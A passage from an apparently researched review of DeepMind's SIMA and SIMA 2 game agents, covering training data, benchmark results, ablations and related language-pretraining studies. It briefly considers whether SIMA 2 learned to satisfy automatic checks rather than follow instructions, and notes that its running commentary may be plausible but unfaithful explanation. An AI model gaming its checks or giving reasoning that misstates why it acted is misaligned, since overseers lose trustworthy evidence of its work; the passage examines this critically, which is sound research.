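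Goat Simulator 3 is the exception, because its images weren't used to fine-tune the vision models. The zero-shot agent did about as well there as the specialist. This is the best evidence that the agent's skills transferred, and not only its vision, though the specialist was probably weak because it had so little training data. Zero-shot results were especially good in WorldLab, but the test there contained many generic tasks, and some of the specialist's recordings came from older versions of the environment.

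Agents with similar overall scores were good at different things. The zero-shot agents could follow general directions such as "go down the hill". They could also grab an object of a named colour, because red looks much the same in every game and the left mouse button is usually used to grab or use things. The specialists were better at interactions specific to their own game but often worse at common skills, which the zero-shot agents had practised in many environments.

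Much of this transfer may come from shared controls and ways of moving, which an agent can learn without language. *NitroGen*'s network learned from 40,000 hours of gameplay video and takes no instructions, but it also did better in a new game after practising on others. SIMA also has to apply words it learned in one game to another. "Hill" and "red" keep their meaning from game to game and appear often in the training data, but the name of a particular machine may appear in only one game.

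Later tests in two new games showed that little else transferred. According to *SIMA 2*, the first agent could generally do only the most basic things in ASKA, such as opening the map or picking up an object right beside it. In Minecraft it managed only two of 50 types of task, harvesting dirt and fighting spiders. The SIMA Team suspect that it struggled partly because Minecraft looks abstract and blocky, and partly because many of the tasks require special knowledge that it lacked.

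## What changed when SIMA 2 was built on Gemini?

The first SIMA agent learned its vocabulary from gameplay recordings, so it struggled when a new game required words or knowledge that the recordings lacked. For SIMA 2, Google DeepMind replaced the separate vision models, text encoder and policy network with a single Gemini model and fine-tuned it to play. The new agent completes about twice as many tasks in the games it trained on. In Minecraft, which neither agent trained on, SIMA 2 had some success on 26 of 50 types of task, compared with two for the first SIMA. It also accepts requests that the first SIMA could not process, such as sketches, but the SIMA Team demonstrated these abilities with examples and did not measure them.

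### Actions written as text

SIMA 2 is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast Gemini model. According to TechCrunch's *Google’s SIMA 2 agent uses Gemini to reason and act*, the version is Gemini 2.5. Gemini Pro is generally more capable, but the SIMA Team chose the faster model because a game keeps running while the model computes its next move.

The agent receives a prompt with the current instruction, recent screen images, and the text that it and the user have produced so far. It outputs text in a fixed format, which an ordinary program translates into key presses, clicks and small mouse movements. The output can also include remarks to the user and internal reasoning, and the agent determines at each step which of these to produce. Gato also used one network for words and actions, but its actions were numbered bins with no prior meaning in language, whereas SIMA 2 writes its actions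 in the vocabulary Gemini already had. The SIMA Team report no comparison with other formats, so it is unclear how much this helps.

Because the model generates its output in order, any reasoning it writes can influence the actions that follow. If $h$ is the recent history, $g$ the instruction, $z$ the reasoning and $a$ the actions, then

$$\pi(z,a\mid h,g)=\pi(z\mid h,g)\,\pi(a\mid h,g,z).$$

In the example of the house coloured like a ripe tomato, the first factor covers identifying the red house, which requires only general knowledge, and the second covers the more familiar problem of walking there. However, the base model may well connect tomatoes with red without written reasoning, and the SIMA Team report no test of the agent with its reasoning switched off.

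### Gameplay, bridge data and reward

*SIMA 2* describes training in two stages, supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of three kinds of data and then reinforcement learning.

| Training material | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Human gameplay, most of the data | Screen images, keyboard and mouse actions, and instructions | Teaches control |
| Bridge data, a relatively small set | Successful gameplay with added reasoning and dialogue | Connects language with action |
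| Gemini's original kind of data | Material unrelated to gameplay | Preserves the base model's abilities |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks | A starting state, an instruction and a way to check success | Improves the agent through practice |

DeepMind collected the human recordings in the same two ways as for the first SIMA. The SIMA Team cut most of these recordings into short clips with one instruction each. They mixed in the kind of data Gemini was originally trained on, because a model that trains only on key presses can lose its ability to converse and reason. SIMA 2 kept most of that ability, though its scores in mathematics and science fell.

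The recordings show which keys a player pressed but not what the player was thinking. To fill this gap, the SIMA Team created bridge data by selecting high-quality clips from all the training environments and having Gemini Pro add reasoning and dialogue. The added text had to match what was visible from the character's position and what the player did. Some clips show a player correcting a mistake or following several instructions in a row. Others include moments without action, so that the agent learns to stand still after finishing a task.

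This reasoning has the same weakness as labels written in hindsight: Gemini Pro supplied a plausible reason for each action, but the player may have had a different one. Training on such examples teaches the agent to produce explanations that fit its behaviour but may not identify what caused it. The agent's running commentary is therefore weaker evidence about how it works than it may appear to a viewer.

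In the final stage, each task consists of a starting state $s_0$, an instruction $g$ and a checking function $v$. The agent plays from $s_0$, and $v$ determines whether it earns a reward. For "gather wood", $v$ could look for the message the game displays when wood enters the player's inventory. Other tasks present a screenshot with a question, and the agent earns a reward for answering correctly. Some tasks also have shaped rewards, which are extra rewards meant to make the agent follow instructions more closely. Classifier-free guidance served a similar purpose in the first SIMA.

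To create these tasks, contractors explored around randomly chosen game states and suggested things to do. The SIMA Team also ran the checking functions over recordings of human play to find moments when a player had achieved something, then paired each achievement with a nearby game state. The team removed tasks that a person could not complete within the time limit. The XLand agents also trained on filtered tasks, but that filter depended on the agent's current ability.

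Commercial games lack a built-in reward, so checking functions supply one, but only for outcomes a program can detect. The SIMA Team report no game scores from before the reinforcement-learning stage, so it is unknown how much the reward contributed to SIMA 2's improvement.

### Sketches, emojis and questions

The recordings of play came with instructions only in English, but *SIMA 2* reports that the agent also carries out tasks when users write in French, German or Mandarin Chinese. It can interpret emojis too, and chops down a tree when a user sends an axe emoji and a tree emoji.

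Users can also draw on an image of the game to indicate a place, a route or an object. In one demonstration, the researchers sketched a tree and asked the agent to find that kind of object and interact with it appropriately. The agent recognised the drawing, found a tree in the game and chopped it down.

SIMA 2 can answer questions that require it to explore a game first. In No Man's Sky, a user asked it to inspect some egg-shaped objects and report what they were made of. It walked over to one, read the on-screen text, and replied that they seemed to be plants containing carbon. The first SIMA produced only actions, so it could have walked there but not replied. The original Gemini model could have read the text from a screenshot, but it had never learned to steer a character to the right spot.

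SIMA 2 can also follow instructions with several parts. One request sent it upstairs, then left into a room with a tentacle, and finally to a virtual-reality headset at the end of a hall. It completed each part and reported its progress.

Most of these examples pair an unusual request with an ordinary action, such as walking to an object or chopping down a tree, and human players had demonstrated many actions of this kind. Gemini seems to have greatly widened the range of ways to ask for a familiar action. This fits the finding in *Toward Agentic Robotics* that general-purpose models are much better at choosing what a robot should do than at controlling its movements. However, the SIMA Team measured performance only with text instructions, so there are no success rates for sketches, and the team reports none for other languages.

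### Success in familiar games

SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025) gives the overall results:

| Player | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| First SIMA agent | 31% |
| SIMA 2 | 65% |
| People | 71% |

SIMA 2 thus closed 34 points of the 40-percentage-point gap between the first agent and people. The tests used the training environments, with new starting states. The people were experienced players who had helped produce the recordings.

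The first agent's 31% is not comparable with its results from 2024, because *SIMA 2* used a larger and much harder set of tests. The old automatic tests could count a task as complete as soon as the right text appeared on the screen. Where it makes sense, the new ones require the text to stay there for several seconds, which rules out some accidental successes. On some tasks, the agent also fails if it performs too many actions after finishing. The SIMA Team also added more sequences of instructions, which an agent passes only if it completes every step.

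The new rules make the tests more realistic, since an agent that keeps pressing keys after opening a menu is of little use. They may also favour SIMA 2, whose bridge data included examples of standing still after a task. DeepMind built the first SIMA before introducing these rules. Some of the 34 points could therefore reflect knowing when to stop rather than how to do the task. We can't tell how many without results for SIMA 2 on the old tests.

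SIMA 2 practised on tasks with automatic checks and was then tested on tasks with automatic checks, so it could also have learned to satisfy the checking functions without properly following the instructions. The human-judged results are evidence against this. The SIMA Team had five people rate each video in a separate set of tasks, and SIMA 2's success rate was again roughly double the first agent's. If SIMA 2 had mainly learned to exploit the automatic checks, the improvement should have been noticeably smaller with human judges.

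Human players could have scored higher with more time. Some tasks had time limits as short as three seconds, and players often ran out of time because of lag, slow reactions or awkward controls. The SIMA Team treat human performance without time limits as the better estimate of what is possible. By that measure, the gap between SIMA 2 and humans is wider than six points.

SIMA 2 came closest to human performance at interaction, such as using a machine or talking to a character, and at managing objects, such as picking up a particular tool or buying a chair. It did worse at gathering resources and at combat. Combat is hard partly because it requires timing, which knowledge from text doesn't supply. To hunt a deer in Valheim, for example, the player usually has to crouch and approach from downwind, attack quickly, and make split-second decisions while chasing the deer if it runs. People also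 found combat hard under the time limits, and did substantially better without them.

### Minecraft and ASKA

The SIMA Team tested SIMA 2 in four kinds of world that were not part of its gameplay training, and measured success rates in two of them.

| World | What was new | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft | Blocky graphics, menus and rules | 50 task types, each with 15 starting configurations | Some success on 26 types |
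| ASKA | Graphics, menus and rules of a recent game | Automatically scored tasks | Over 10% ahead of the first SIMA |
| The Gunk | A dark, story-driven game with a suction tool | A person gave instructions throughout | Reached a checkpoint 15–20 minutes into the game |
| Genie 3 worlds | Photorealistic scenes | Selected examples, mainly navigation | Reached various places and objects |

Minecraft and ASKA test different things because Gemini had access to much more information about Minecraft. People have discussed Minecraft online for many years, so Gemini will have encountered its tools, monsters and crafting recipes many times. The agent had never played the game, but it had information from Gemini about what a zombie looks like there and how to obtain cobblestone. The Minecraft tasks therefore test whether an agent can apply knowledge from text and images using controls it learned in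 other games.

ASKA went on sale in June 2024 as an unfinished early-access version, and far less has been written about it, so the agent has to rely more on skills from other games and on what it can work out from the screen. Gemini may still have encountered some material about ASKA, because the game had been available for 17 months when Google DeepMind announced SIMA 2. ASKA also resembles Valheim, one of the training games. Both are survival games with a Norse setting in which players gather resources, build and fight. Success in ASKA is therefore good evidence that the agent can cope with unfamiliar menus and graphics, but weaker evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar kind of game.

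In ASKA, SIMA 2 found a campfire by looking around, walking towards what might be one in the distance and confirming that it had arrived. It also chose the right buttons in new menus by reading their labels. In Minecraft, it collected coal, cobblestone and logs, and fought spiders, zombies and skeletons.

Gemini broadened what the agent could do in a new game much more than it improved the agent's reliability there. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 had some success on 26 types of task. The first agent succeeded on only two types out of 50, so its overall score cannot have exceeded 4%. The SIMA Team state that SIMA 2 outperformed the first agent by "over 10%" in each game, which must mean percentage points, since a relative improvement of 10% could hardly turn two types of task into 26. If SIMA 2's lead in Minecraft was only slightly more than ten points, it failed most of its attempts even on the types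 of task that it sometimes completed.

The researchers tested how hard these tasks are for beginners by recruiting people who played video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft. On their first attempts, the players completed roughly 32% of 25 ASKA tasks and 19% of 16 Minecraft tasks. The SIMA Team conclude that SIMA 2's initial ability is approaching that of a person new to the game.

The SIMA Team warn that this comparison needs care. People more often ran out of time, while the agent more often searched in the wrong places. The researchers counted only people's first attempts, because people learned the basics of a game within two or three tasks and were then no longer beginners. The human baseline is therefore lower than it would be with practice. The researchers did not test whether keeping a few attempts in memory would help SIMA 2, as it helps the Adaptive Agent.

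### The Gunk and photorealistic worlds

In The Gunk, the player clears a planet of slime with a handheld suction device that works unlike anything in SIMA 2's training games. The agent inferred from the on-screen words "absorb" and "hold" that it had to hold down the left mouse button. It also scanned objects, climbed ledges and jumped over gaps. A person chose each instruction, so the test shows that the agent could carry out unfamiliar steps, but not that it could work out what the game required next. The SIMA Team stopped at the checkpoint and did not test where the agent would fail.

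Genie 3 is a world model, which generates what happens next in an environment in response to actions. The researchers used it to create realistic towns and landscapes, where SIMA 2 found its way to named places and objects. In a demonstration described by TechCrunch, these included benches, trees and butterflies. Google DeepMind has since replaced Genie 3 with Genie 4, which adds sound and more advanced physics.

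The scenes were new, because Genie 3 had just generated them, and very different from the games in SIMA 2's fine-tuning data. But they may have been closer to the base model's training data than Minecraft was, since Gemini had trained on a vast number of images from the internet. Reed and colleagues gave a similar explanation for Gato's result on the apple-foraging task. SIMA 2 may get most of the visual knowledge it needs in a photorealistic world from Gemini, and its ability to move around from the games.

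The SIMA Team see these worlds as a step towards controlling robots. Frederic Besse, one of the agent's developers, told TechCrunch that SIMA 2 is more about understanding what needs doing than controlling joints and wheels. Google DeepMind trained its robotics models separately from SIMA. The Genie 3 examples still used keyboard and mouse controls, so they do not test the physical control a robot needs.

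### Short memory and long tasks

SIMA 2 keeps only a short stretch of recent play in its context window, because a longer context would slow its responses. The SIMA Team also list long, multi-step tasks, precise control and understanding complex 3D scenes as unsolved problems. Long tasks may be difficult partly because most gameplay clips in the training data contain a single instruction, so the agent learns little from them about choosing the next one.

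In one set-up, a slower model, Gemini Pro, takes over some of the planning. It watches the recent video at intervals and sends SIMA 2 written instructions. Each time, it also writes itself a summary so that it can remember events that have left the context window. Together, the two models built a campfire by following a diagram with several steps. When a user told them to do the opposite of every later instruction, they did so through a series of requests. *SIMA 2* presents these as demonstrations, without success rates.

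Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result in *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. He said that earlier attempts to train one system on multiple games had not succeeded and that playing in real time from images alone is "hard mode". He was open to the idea that the work could help robotics, but said that the real world is both harder and easier than video games. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research told SiliconANGLE that the agent had come close to human level within 18 months and might soon surpass people at solving problems. His first claim is consistent with the overall score in familiar games, but the tests provide little support for the second because they consisted largely of short tasks.

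In August 2026, Google DeepMind still presented SIMA 2 as its current game agent. That month, *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) described a research partnership with the studio behind EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players share one persistent universe and plans can take months or years. Moufarek and Bolton want to use the game to study memory, long-term planning and learning new skills without forgetting old ones. The work begins in an offline copy of the game, and they report no results from agents playing it.

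Newer Gemini models have completed a very long task in Minecraft. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents won after just over 27 hours, during which they wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times. Unlike SIMA 2, which turns screen images into key presses and mouse movements, they controlled their characters through Mineflayer, a programming library for Minecraft bots.

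## How much do pretrained encoders and language input each contribute?

SIMA 2 copes with new games far better than the first SIMA agent did. The language knowledge it inherited from Gemini may explain the improvement, but so may better vision from pretraining. Agents can also learn to follow instructions without any pretrained knowledge, as the agent of Hermann and colleagues did. Researchers therefore need separate experiments to test whether an agent uses its instructions, whether it benefits from pretrained vision and whether it benefits from pretrained language knowledge. Tests of the first SIMA provide clear evidence about instructions and fairly good evidence about vision. They can't show whether pretrained language knowledge helps, because SIMA's text encoder started with random weights.

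### Removing the instructions

Abi Raad and colleagues trained a version of SIMA that received no instructions in training or testing. It could learn only what players usually do in each situation, which is sometimes enough to complete a task. For example, an agent that sees a carrot, a knife and a cutting board can guess that it should cut the carrot. DeepMind aimed to test SIMA in scenes that allow several different actions, so that such guesses would not be mistaken for understanding. Many tasks in the research environments include distractor objects, and the agent fails immediately if it interacts with one. Other tasks replace the instruction partway through to test whether the agent switches to the new one.

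The version without instructions did very poorly in all seven environments (p < 0.001 in each). On the separate set of No Man's Sky tasks, it succeeded in 11% of attempts, compared with SIMA's 34%. SIMA therefore relied on its instructions, and typical play was rarely enough to pass the tests. Some tasks in that set, such as "walk forward", are things a player might well do anyway, which probably explains part of the 11%.

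The experiment doesn't measure how well SIMA understood English, because an agent could succeed by treating each phrase as an arbitrary code whose meaning it had learned from the recordings.

### Replacing the pretrained vision models

In another ablation, Abi Raad and colleagues replaced SIMA's two pretrained vision models, SPARC and Phenaki, with a ResNet, a standard vision network, trained from scratch on the gameplay recordings. SIMA did substantially better than this version overall (p < 0.001), but the benefit varied between environments. The p-values were 0.0002 in two environments, 0.032 and 0.041 in two more, and 0.052, 0.14 and 0.244 in the other three.

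These figures come from permutation tests. If two agents are equally good, swapping their results on a task should make no systematic difference. The test repeatedly swaps results on randomly chosen tasks and counts how often the average difference between the agents is at least as large as the real one. A p-value of 0.14 means this happened in 14% of repetitions.

Three of the seven environments miss the usual threshold of 0.05. A strict correction for seven tests would lower the threshold to about 0.007, which only two environments would meet. Pretraining may still have helped in the others, since a test with a limited number of tasks can easily miss a moderate benefit.

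The p-values understate the uncertainty, because DeepMind trained each ablated agent only once but trained SIMA three times. The tests account for variation between tasks but not for a lucky or unlucky training run. Bad luck probably doesn't explain why the agent without instructions failed so severely everywhere, but luck is harder to rule out for the smaller differences in the vision experiment.

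Replacing the pretrained encoders with a ResNet also changed more than the pretraining. The cleanest comparison would have used the same vision models with random weights, but training those encoders as part of the agent had worked poorly in preliminary experiments. DeepMind had also fine-tuned Phenaki to predict video from the games, and the ResNet had no such training. In the block-pushing experiments of Żołna and colleagues, this kind of fine-tuning tripled an agent's success rate. Some of the apparent benefit of internet data may therefore come from the extra training on game video.

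Abi Raad and colleagues conclude that internet-scale knowledge helps an agent learn to act. This is reasonable for visual knowledge, but the experiment did not directly test pretrained language knowledge, because both versions had an untrained text encoder. Language may have contributed indirectly, since SPARC learned its visual features by matching images with text.

### New combinations of familiar words

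An agent can learn to follow some instructions it wasn't trained on, even without language pretraining. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, trained an agent from scratch with rewards in a simulated 3D room. It learned to find all the objects in a set and to lift some of them, and could then lift the others on request almost perfectly. In a harder version, the agent practised lifting all the objects and putting some of them on a bed or a tray. It then put the remaining objects in the right place more than 90% of the time.

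Negation was more difficult. The agent stood in a room with two objects, one of them a box, and had to find something that was not a box. It had learned all the object names but had practised negation with only some of them:

| Object names practised with "not" | Success with other names |
|---|---|
| 6 | 40% |
| 40 | 60% |
| 100 | 78% |

After practice with six names, the agent went to the object it should have avoided more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Hill and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to treat "not a box" as a name for the other objects in its negation training. Practice with more names largely corrected this without any outside text.

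The environment mattered too. Hill and colleagues tested the putting task in the 3D room and in a flat grid seen from a fixed point above. After practising putting with only three objects, the agent placed new objects correctly 63% of the time in the 3D room but only 40% in the grid. When the grid view was centred on the agent, its score rose to 60%. The task and the form of the instructions stayed the same, so the change of viewpoint alone produced a gain that an observer might have credited to better language understanding.

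Hill and colleagues also tested whether the agent learned from its instructions to break the world into reusable parts such as colours and shapes. In a collecting game, one agent received the name of the target object and another had to discover the target by trial. After episodes with a wrong first guess were excluded, both agents could handle new combinations of colour and shape, and the difference between them became negligible with enough training. Hill and colleagues consider this suggestive but not conclusive. If it holds more widely, some of the generalisation in instruction-following agents comes from varied visual experience and depends little on language.

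### New words for familiar things

An agent that has only ever read "pillow" can't work out what "cushion" means just by being good at combining known words. In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) tested whether a pretrained language model could solve this problem. They encoded the instructions with BERT, which Google had trained on a large body of text. The vision and control networks started from scratch and learned from rewards. In comparison agents, the text encoder also started from scratch. The first SIMA's ablations lack this comparison.

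During training, every agent received instructions such as "Find a pillow" or "Put a mug on the tray", all built from fixed templates. The researchers kept BERT's weights frozen because long training on so few sentences would have fitted it too closely to the templates. BERT turns words with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. A policy that responds correctly to the numbers for "pillow" therefore has a good chance of responding correctly to those for "cushion".

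For the final test, the researchers replaced nouns with synonyms and collected instructions from people. To get natural wording for the putting task, they showed people a red object and a white one and asked them to tell somebody to place the red object on the white one without mentioning the colours. The answers contained 180 different words, compared with 19 in the templates, and included typing errors such as "place the rail on tthe bed".

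| Text encoder | Finding, people's wording | Putting, synonyms for both nouns | Putting, people's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 66% | 10% | 42% |
| Untrained, with typing errors added in training | 69% | 13% | 56% |
| BERT's separate word vectors only | 64% | 36% | 55% |
| Complete BERT | 76% | 57% | 49% |
| Complete BERT with an added learned layer and typing errors in training | 73% | 70% | 70% |
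| Human players | 75% | Not tested | 69% |

Random choices would succeed 50% of the time on finding tasks and 17% on putting tasks. With the original templates, all the encoders did about equally well, scoring between 97% and 99% on putting. Pretrained language knowledge therefore helped greatly with synonyms but made no difference to familiar commands. Much of the benefit came from BERT's ability to interpret words in context. Its individual word vectors, used without context, helped when one word was replaced by a synonym but much less when both nouns changed.

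For instructions that people had typed, handling misspellings mattered about as much as understanding meaning. On the putting task, the complete BERT scored only 49% without training on typing errors, less than an encoder that had this training but no pretraining. BERT's way of splitting words into fragments also helped with misspellings, and the researchers could get part of that benefit without any pretraining. If they had compared only the ordinary encoder without pretraining (42%) with the best BERT agent (70%), they would have credited the whole improvement to language knowledge. When both agents were trained with typing errors, the gap was 14 points.

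The best agents scored about as well as the human players, but this comparison rests on five people playing twenty episodes of each task. Those people sometimes failed because the instruction was ambiguous, such as a request to put "a toy" on the bed when every object could count as one. The experiment also used only one simulated room and a small set of objects. Even so, the results suggest that a pretrained text encoder might have helped SIMA little with instructions like those in the gameplay recordings, and much more with requests in unfamiliar words.

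### Language that shapes learning

Language knowledge can also help during training, even if the finished agent makes no direct use of it. Researchers who train agents by reward often encourage exploration with a bonus for novelty. The agent then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t^{e}+\beta r_t^{i}\big)\Big],$$

where $r_t^{e}$ is the reward for the task, $r_t^{i}$ is the bonus and $\beta$ sets its weight. The difficulty lies in deciding what counts as new. A television showing static produces a new image at every step, so an agent that earns a bonus for new images may watch it forever. A person would describe every one of those images in the same words.

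In *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations*, Tam, Roy and colleagues (2022) measured novelty with vision models trained on captioned photographs. The policy learned from scratch and never received the pretrained features. In a simulated house, agents rewarded for this novelty learned to lift and place objects with 50 to 70% better sample efficiency than agents with an ordinary novelty bonus. For finding an object among many others, the gain was 18 to 38%. In a simulated city where novelty was the only reward, they visited about twice as much of the map.

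Two control experiments help identify the cause. In the first, Tam and colleagues used captions from the simulator and rewarded an agent for reaching scenes it could not yet caption well. Another agent received mismatched captions, which occurred about as often as the real ones but grouped scenes by arbitrary visual features. This second agent still learned the simple lifting task faster than an agent with a purely visual bonus, but it failed at placing and finding objects. The advantage on the harder tasks thus depended on captions that grouped scenes by meaning.

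In the second, they replaced the caption-trained vision model with one trained to classify single objects. The replacement helped with lifting and placing but made exploration worse in the finding task, where scenes are more complex. The two models had learned from different images as well as different labels, so this control doesn't fully isolate the effect of language. It still suggests that pretrained vision models vary in usefulness and that captions may be one reason. SIMA's ablation removed a caption-trained model and a video model together, so it could not reveal such a difference.

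Language can help even an agent that starts with no knowledge of it. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, gave agents four objects and rewarded them for choosing the odd one out, which might differ in colour, texture, size, shape or position. Some agents also had to predict short explanations of why a choice was right or wrong, which a program generated during training. These agents solved the task more than 90% of the time. In the 3D version, agents trained on reward alone remained near chance.

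Lampinen and colleagues then made the rule ambiguous during training by making the correct object unique in colour, shape and texture. At test time, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour. Agents whose explanations had mentioned only shape, or only texture, chose by that feature more than 85% of the time. All the agents were rewarded in the same way, so the explanations determined which rule they learned.

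The explanations helped only when they were relevant and the agent had to predict them. Random ones brought no benefit, and neither did correct ones supplied only as input. The same may be true of the reasoning in SIMA 2's bridge data. Practice at producing it may improve what the network learns about the game, but only if the reasoning identifies what mattered.

These results also make the ablation without instructions harder to interpret. That agent could not know what to do at test time, but it may also have learned worse features because it had no words to connect with what was on the screen. Testing the normal SIMA agent with its instructions hidden would separate the two effects. This agent could already act without an instruction, because classifier-free guidance requires it.

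### Adding data to a pretrained game agent

*Game-TARS* provides evidence on how general data affects a much larger system. ByteDance built this keyboard-and-mouse agent from a pretrained vision-language model and measured how its success on Minecraft tasks changed with more training data. Adding 200 billion tokens from other games raised the success rate from 42% to 65%. Also adding captions, questions about images and video, and recordings of agents doing other computer work raised it to 72%.

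Gameplay from other games thus brought a gain of 23 percentage points, and the more general data added another 7. The 7-point gain does not isolate the contribution of language knowledge, because the starting model already had extensive language knowledge, the last step combined several kinds of data, and each step increased the total amount of training. The experiment shows what further data adds to a pretrained model. Measuring the value of the original pretraining would require a version trained from scratch.

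ByteDance also built versions of the agent on two different pretrained models. On Minecraft tasks that involve exploring and handling objects, the version based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 72% for a version based on ByteDance's own model. But the Qwen version had trained only on game data, so we can't tell whether the model or the data caused the gap.

*Game-TARS* also includes a test of written reasoning, which *SIMA 2* lacks:

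| When the agent reasons | Minecraft tasks | Doom, reward | 2048, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55% | 13.2 | 445 |
| At every step | 45% | 7.2 | 986 |
| At selected steps | 63% | 11.5 | 924 |

Reasoning doubled the score in 2048, a number puzzle that rewards planning, and reduced it in Doom, a fast shooting game. Constant reasoning slowed the agent down, and the agent sometimes stopped early after wrongly concluding that it had reached its goal. In Minecraft, occasional reasoning improved results by 8 points. Agents with the same language knowledge can therefore differ noticeably in success depending on whether they reason.

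Pretraining on language didn't guarantee that an agent used its instructions, either. After training on gameplay, Game-TARS pressed the space bar to jump even when its prompt assigned jumping to the up arrow. It also tended to press W, the usual key for walking forward, whatever the situation. ByteDance addressed this by randomly reassigning keys in the training data and describing the new controls in the prompt, so the agent had to read the prompt to predict the right key. The first SIMA, by contrast, relied heavily on its instructions even though its text encoder had no pretraining.

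### Why SIMA 2 is not an ablation of SIMA

Google DeepMind changed the language knowledge between the first SIMA and SIMA 2, but also the size and design of the network, the data, the action format and the training method. An ablation would change only one component and keep the rest, so comparing the two agents does not isolate the effect of language knowledge.

SIMA 2 also changed the vision component. In Minecraft, it succeeded on many more types of task than SIMA 1. Gemini may have helped because it could recognise a blocky zombie or because its training text explained how to obtain cobblestone, but the scores don't separate the two.

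If the SIMA Team compared SIMA 2 with the main 2024 version of SIMA, part of SIMA 2's advantage in familiar games comes from games that only the newer agent had trained on. The 2024 version, which Abi Raad and colleagues described, had not trained on Hydroneer or Wobbly Life, and DeepMind added Space Engineers later. *SIMA 2* counts all three among its training games and includes them in its overall results.

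Some of SIMA 2's new abilities, such as following instructions in German, must still come from Gemini, because SIMA 2 did not learn them from the gameplay recordings. It is unclear how much of the increase in success rates comes from language knowledge, since most of the scored tasks used plain English instructions. Hill and colleagues' experiment with BERT suggests that pretrained language should matter least for such instructions, at least in familiar games.

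### A matched experiment

The simplest informative experiment would be to put a pretrained text encoder into the first SIMA and keep the same vision models, recordings and training method. That would repeat the BERT experiment in commercial games. If the two text encoders had the same design, any difference in success could come only from the pretraining.

To explain SIMA 2, researchers would have to go further and vary vision and language separately. Let $S_{vl}$ be an agent's success rate, where $v$ is 1 if its vision is pretrained and 0 if not, and $l$ does the same for language. The benefit of pretrained language is

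$$S_{11}-S_{10}$$

for an agent with pretrained vision, and $S_{01}-S_{00}$ for one without. The two may differ a lot. Knowing that cobblestone comes from stone is of little use to an agent that can't recognise stone.

All four agents would need the same gameplay data, action format and amount of training. Researchers could first train them without reasoning or reinforcement learning, then add bridge data, reasoning and reinforcement learning one at a time. They should train each agent several times, since small differences between single runs are hard to interpret, as the results for SIMA's vision models show.

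Comparisons should also vary the amount of gameplay data, because results from one amount might be misleading. *Game-TARS* reports that actions aimed at named on-screen items worked better than raw keyboard and mouse actions when data was scarce, but raw actions gained more from additional data. The value of pretraining could similarly change with the amount of data.

The tests should include familiar tasks in familiar words, the same tasks in new words, and games the agent hasn't trained on. Some of those games should be widely discussed online, and others should be too recent to appear in the language model's training data. If pretrained language mainly helps an agent understand requests, its advantage should be largest for new wording. If it mainly supplies facts about games, the advantage should be large in a widely discussed game like Minecraft and much smaller in a recent one.

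This experiment would be hard to run on Gemini, because Gemini learned vision and language together. Resetting its language weights would also destroy much of the path from image to action. Researchers would probably have to pretrain several smaller models of the same design on the same images, with different amounts of text. A large network with random weights may also learn poorly from gameplay alone, as SIMA's vision encoders did when DeepMind tried to train them that way. The comparison should therefore include a smaller network that is known to train well from scratch.

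Zhang and colleagues already did part of this programme for robots in VLM4VLA, but their comparison with training from scratch measures only the combined benefit of pretrained vision and language. Their results on fine-tuning each part concern adaptation, so they don't show which part's pretraining helped more.

Groups outside Google DeepMind could try the experiment in games too, perhaps starting from *Lumine* (2025), an open recipe for building generalist agents in 3D open worlds. Google DeepMind could partly answer the question with less work by testing SIMA 2 with its reasoning switched off and reporting its game scores from before reinforcement learning.

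## Can a language model act in a 3D world without training in one?

In 2025, the SIMA Team tested pretrained models without gameplay training, and the models failed almost completely. Isolating Gemini's contribution to SIMA 2 would require the opposite experiment, which keeps the gameplay training and removes the pretraining. In 2026, newer general-purpose models completed many tasks in simulated 3D worlds without any change to their weights. The clearest successes came where the simulation paused until the model acted or where other software controlled the fast movements.

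*SIMA 2* reports that Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. Their prompts explained how to write actions, but neither model had trained on the gameplay recordings. The SIMA 2 agent, which began as a Flash-Lite model, completed about 65% of tasks in the same environments, so nearly all of its success there came from the added training. The SIMA Team conclude that competent action in such worlds "is not an emergent property of current large-scale pretraining" on language and images.

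### Why the Gemini models failed

The SIMA Team give no breakdown of the failures, and very different faults could produce the same low score. A model may write its key presses in a form the software can't read. It may answer too late, choose the right movement but carry it out clumsily, or misunderstand what is on the screen.

Formatting errors are probably not the main cause, because the SIMA Team put considerable effort into prompts that would make the models produce valid actions. The models may also have been at a disadvantage on tasks that require the agent to stop when it has finished, because only SIMA 2 had trained on examples of this.

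Speed must matter in tests with time limits as short as three seconds. But Flash-Lite, the faster of the two models, scored less than half as much as Pro. If delay had been the main problem, Flash-Lite should have scored higher.

Other game tests measure the effect of delay directly. VideoGameBench (2025) uses popular video games and has a Lite version that pauses while the model works out its answer. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites VideoGameBench as evidence that delay is a major reason why such models fail at real-time games. BALROG (2025) consists of 2D and text games, including the dungeon game NetHack. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) has since put BALROG's tasks into a larger set of games with two modes. In one mode the game waits for each decision, and in the other it advances by the model's typical response time.

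Progress has been fast in games that pause while the model replies. In April 2026, *GameWorld* found that even the best agent was far from human ability in its browser games. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 84.1% of GameWorld episodes with the game paused during replies. When Zhao and colleagues let the game keep running, the same model with the same software succeeded in only 42.9%. The model typically took about six seconds to reply, and each reply produced at most one action, based on an image from before the delay.

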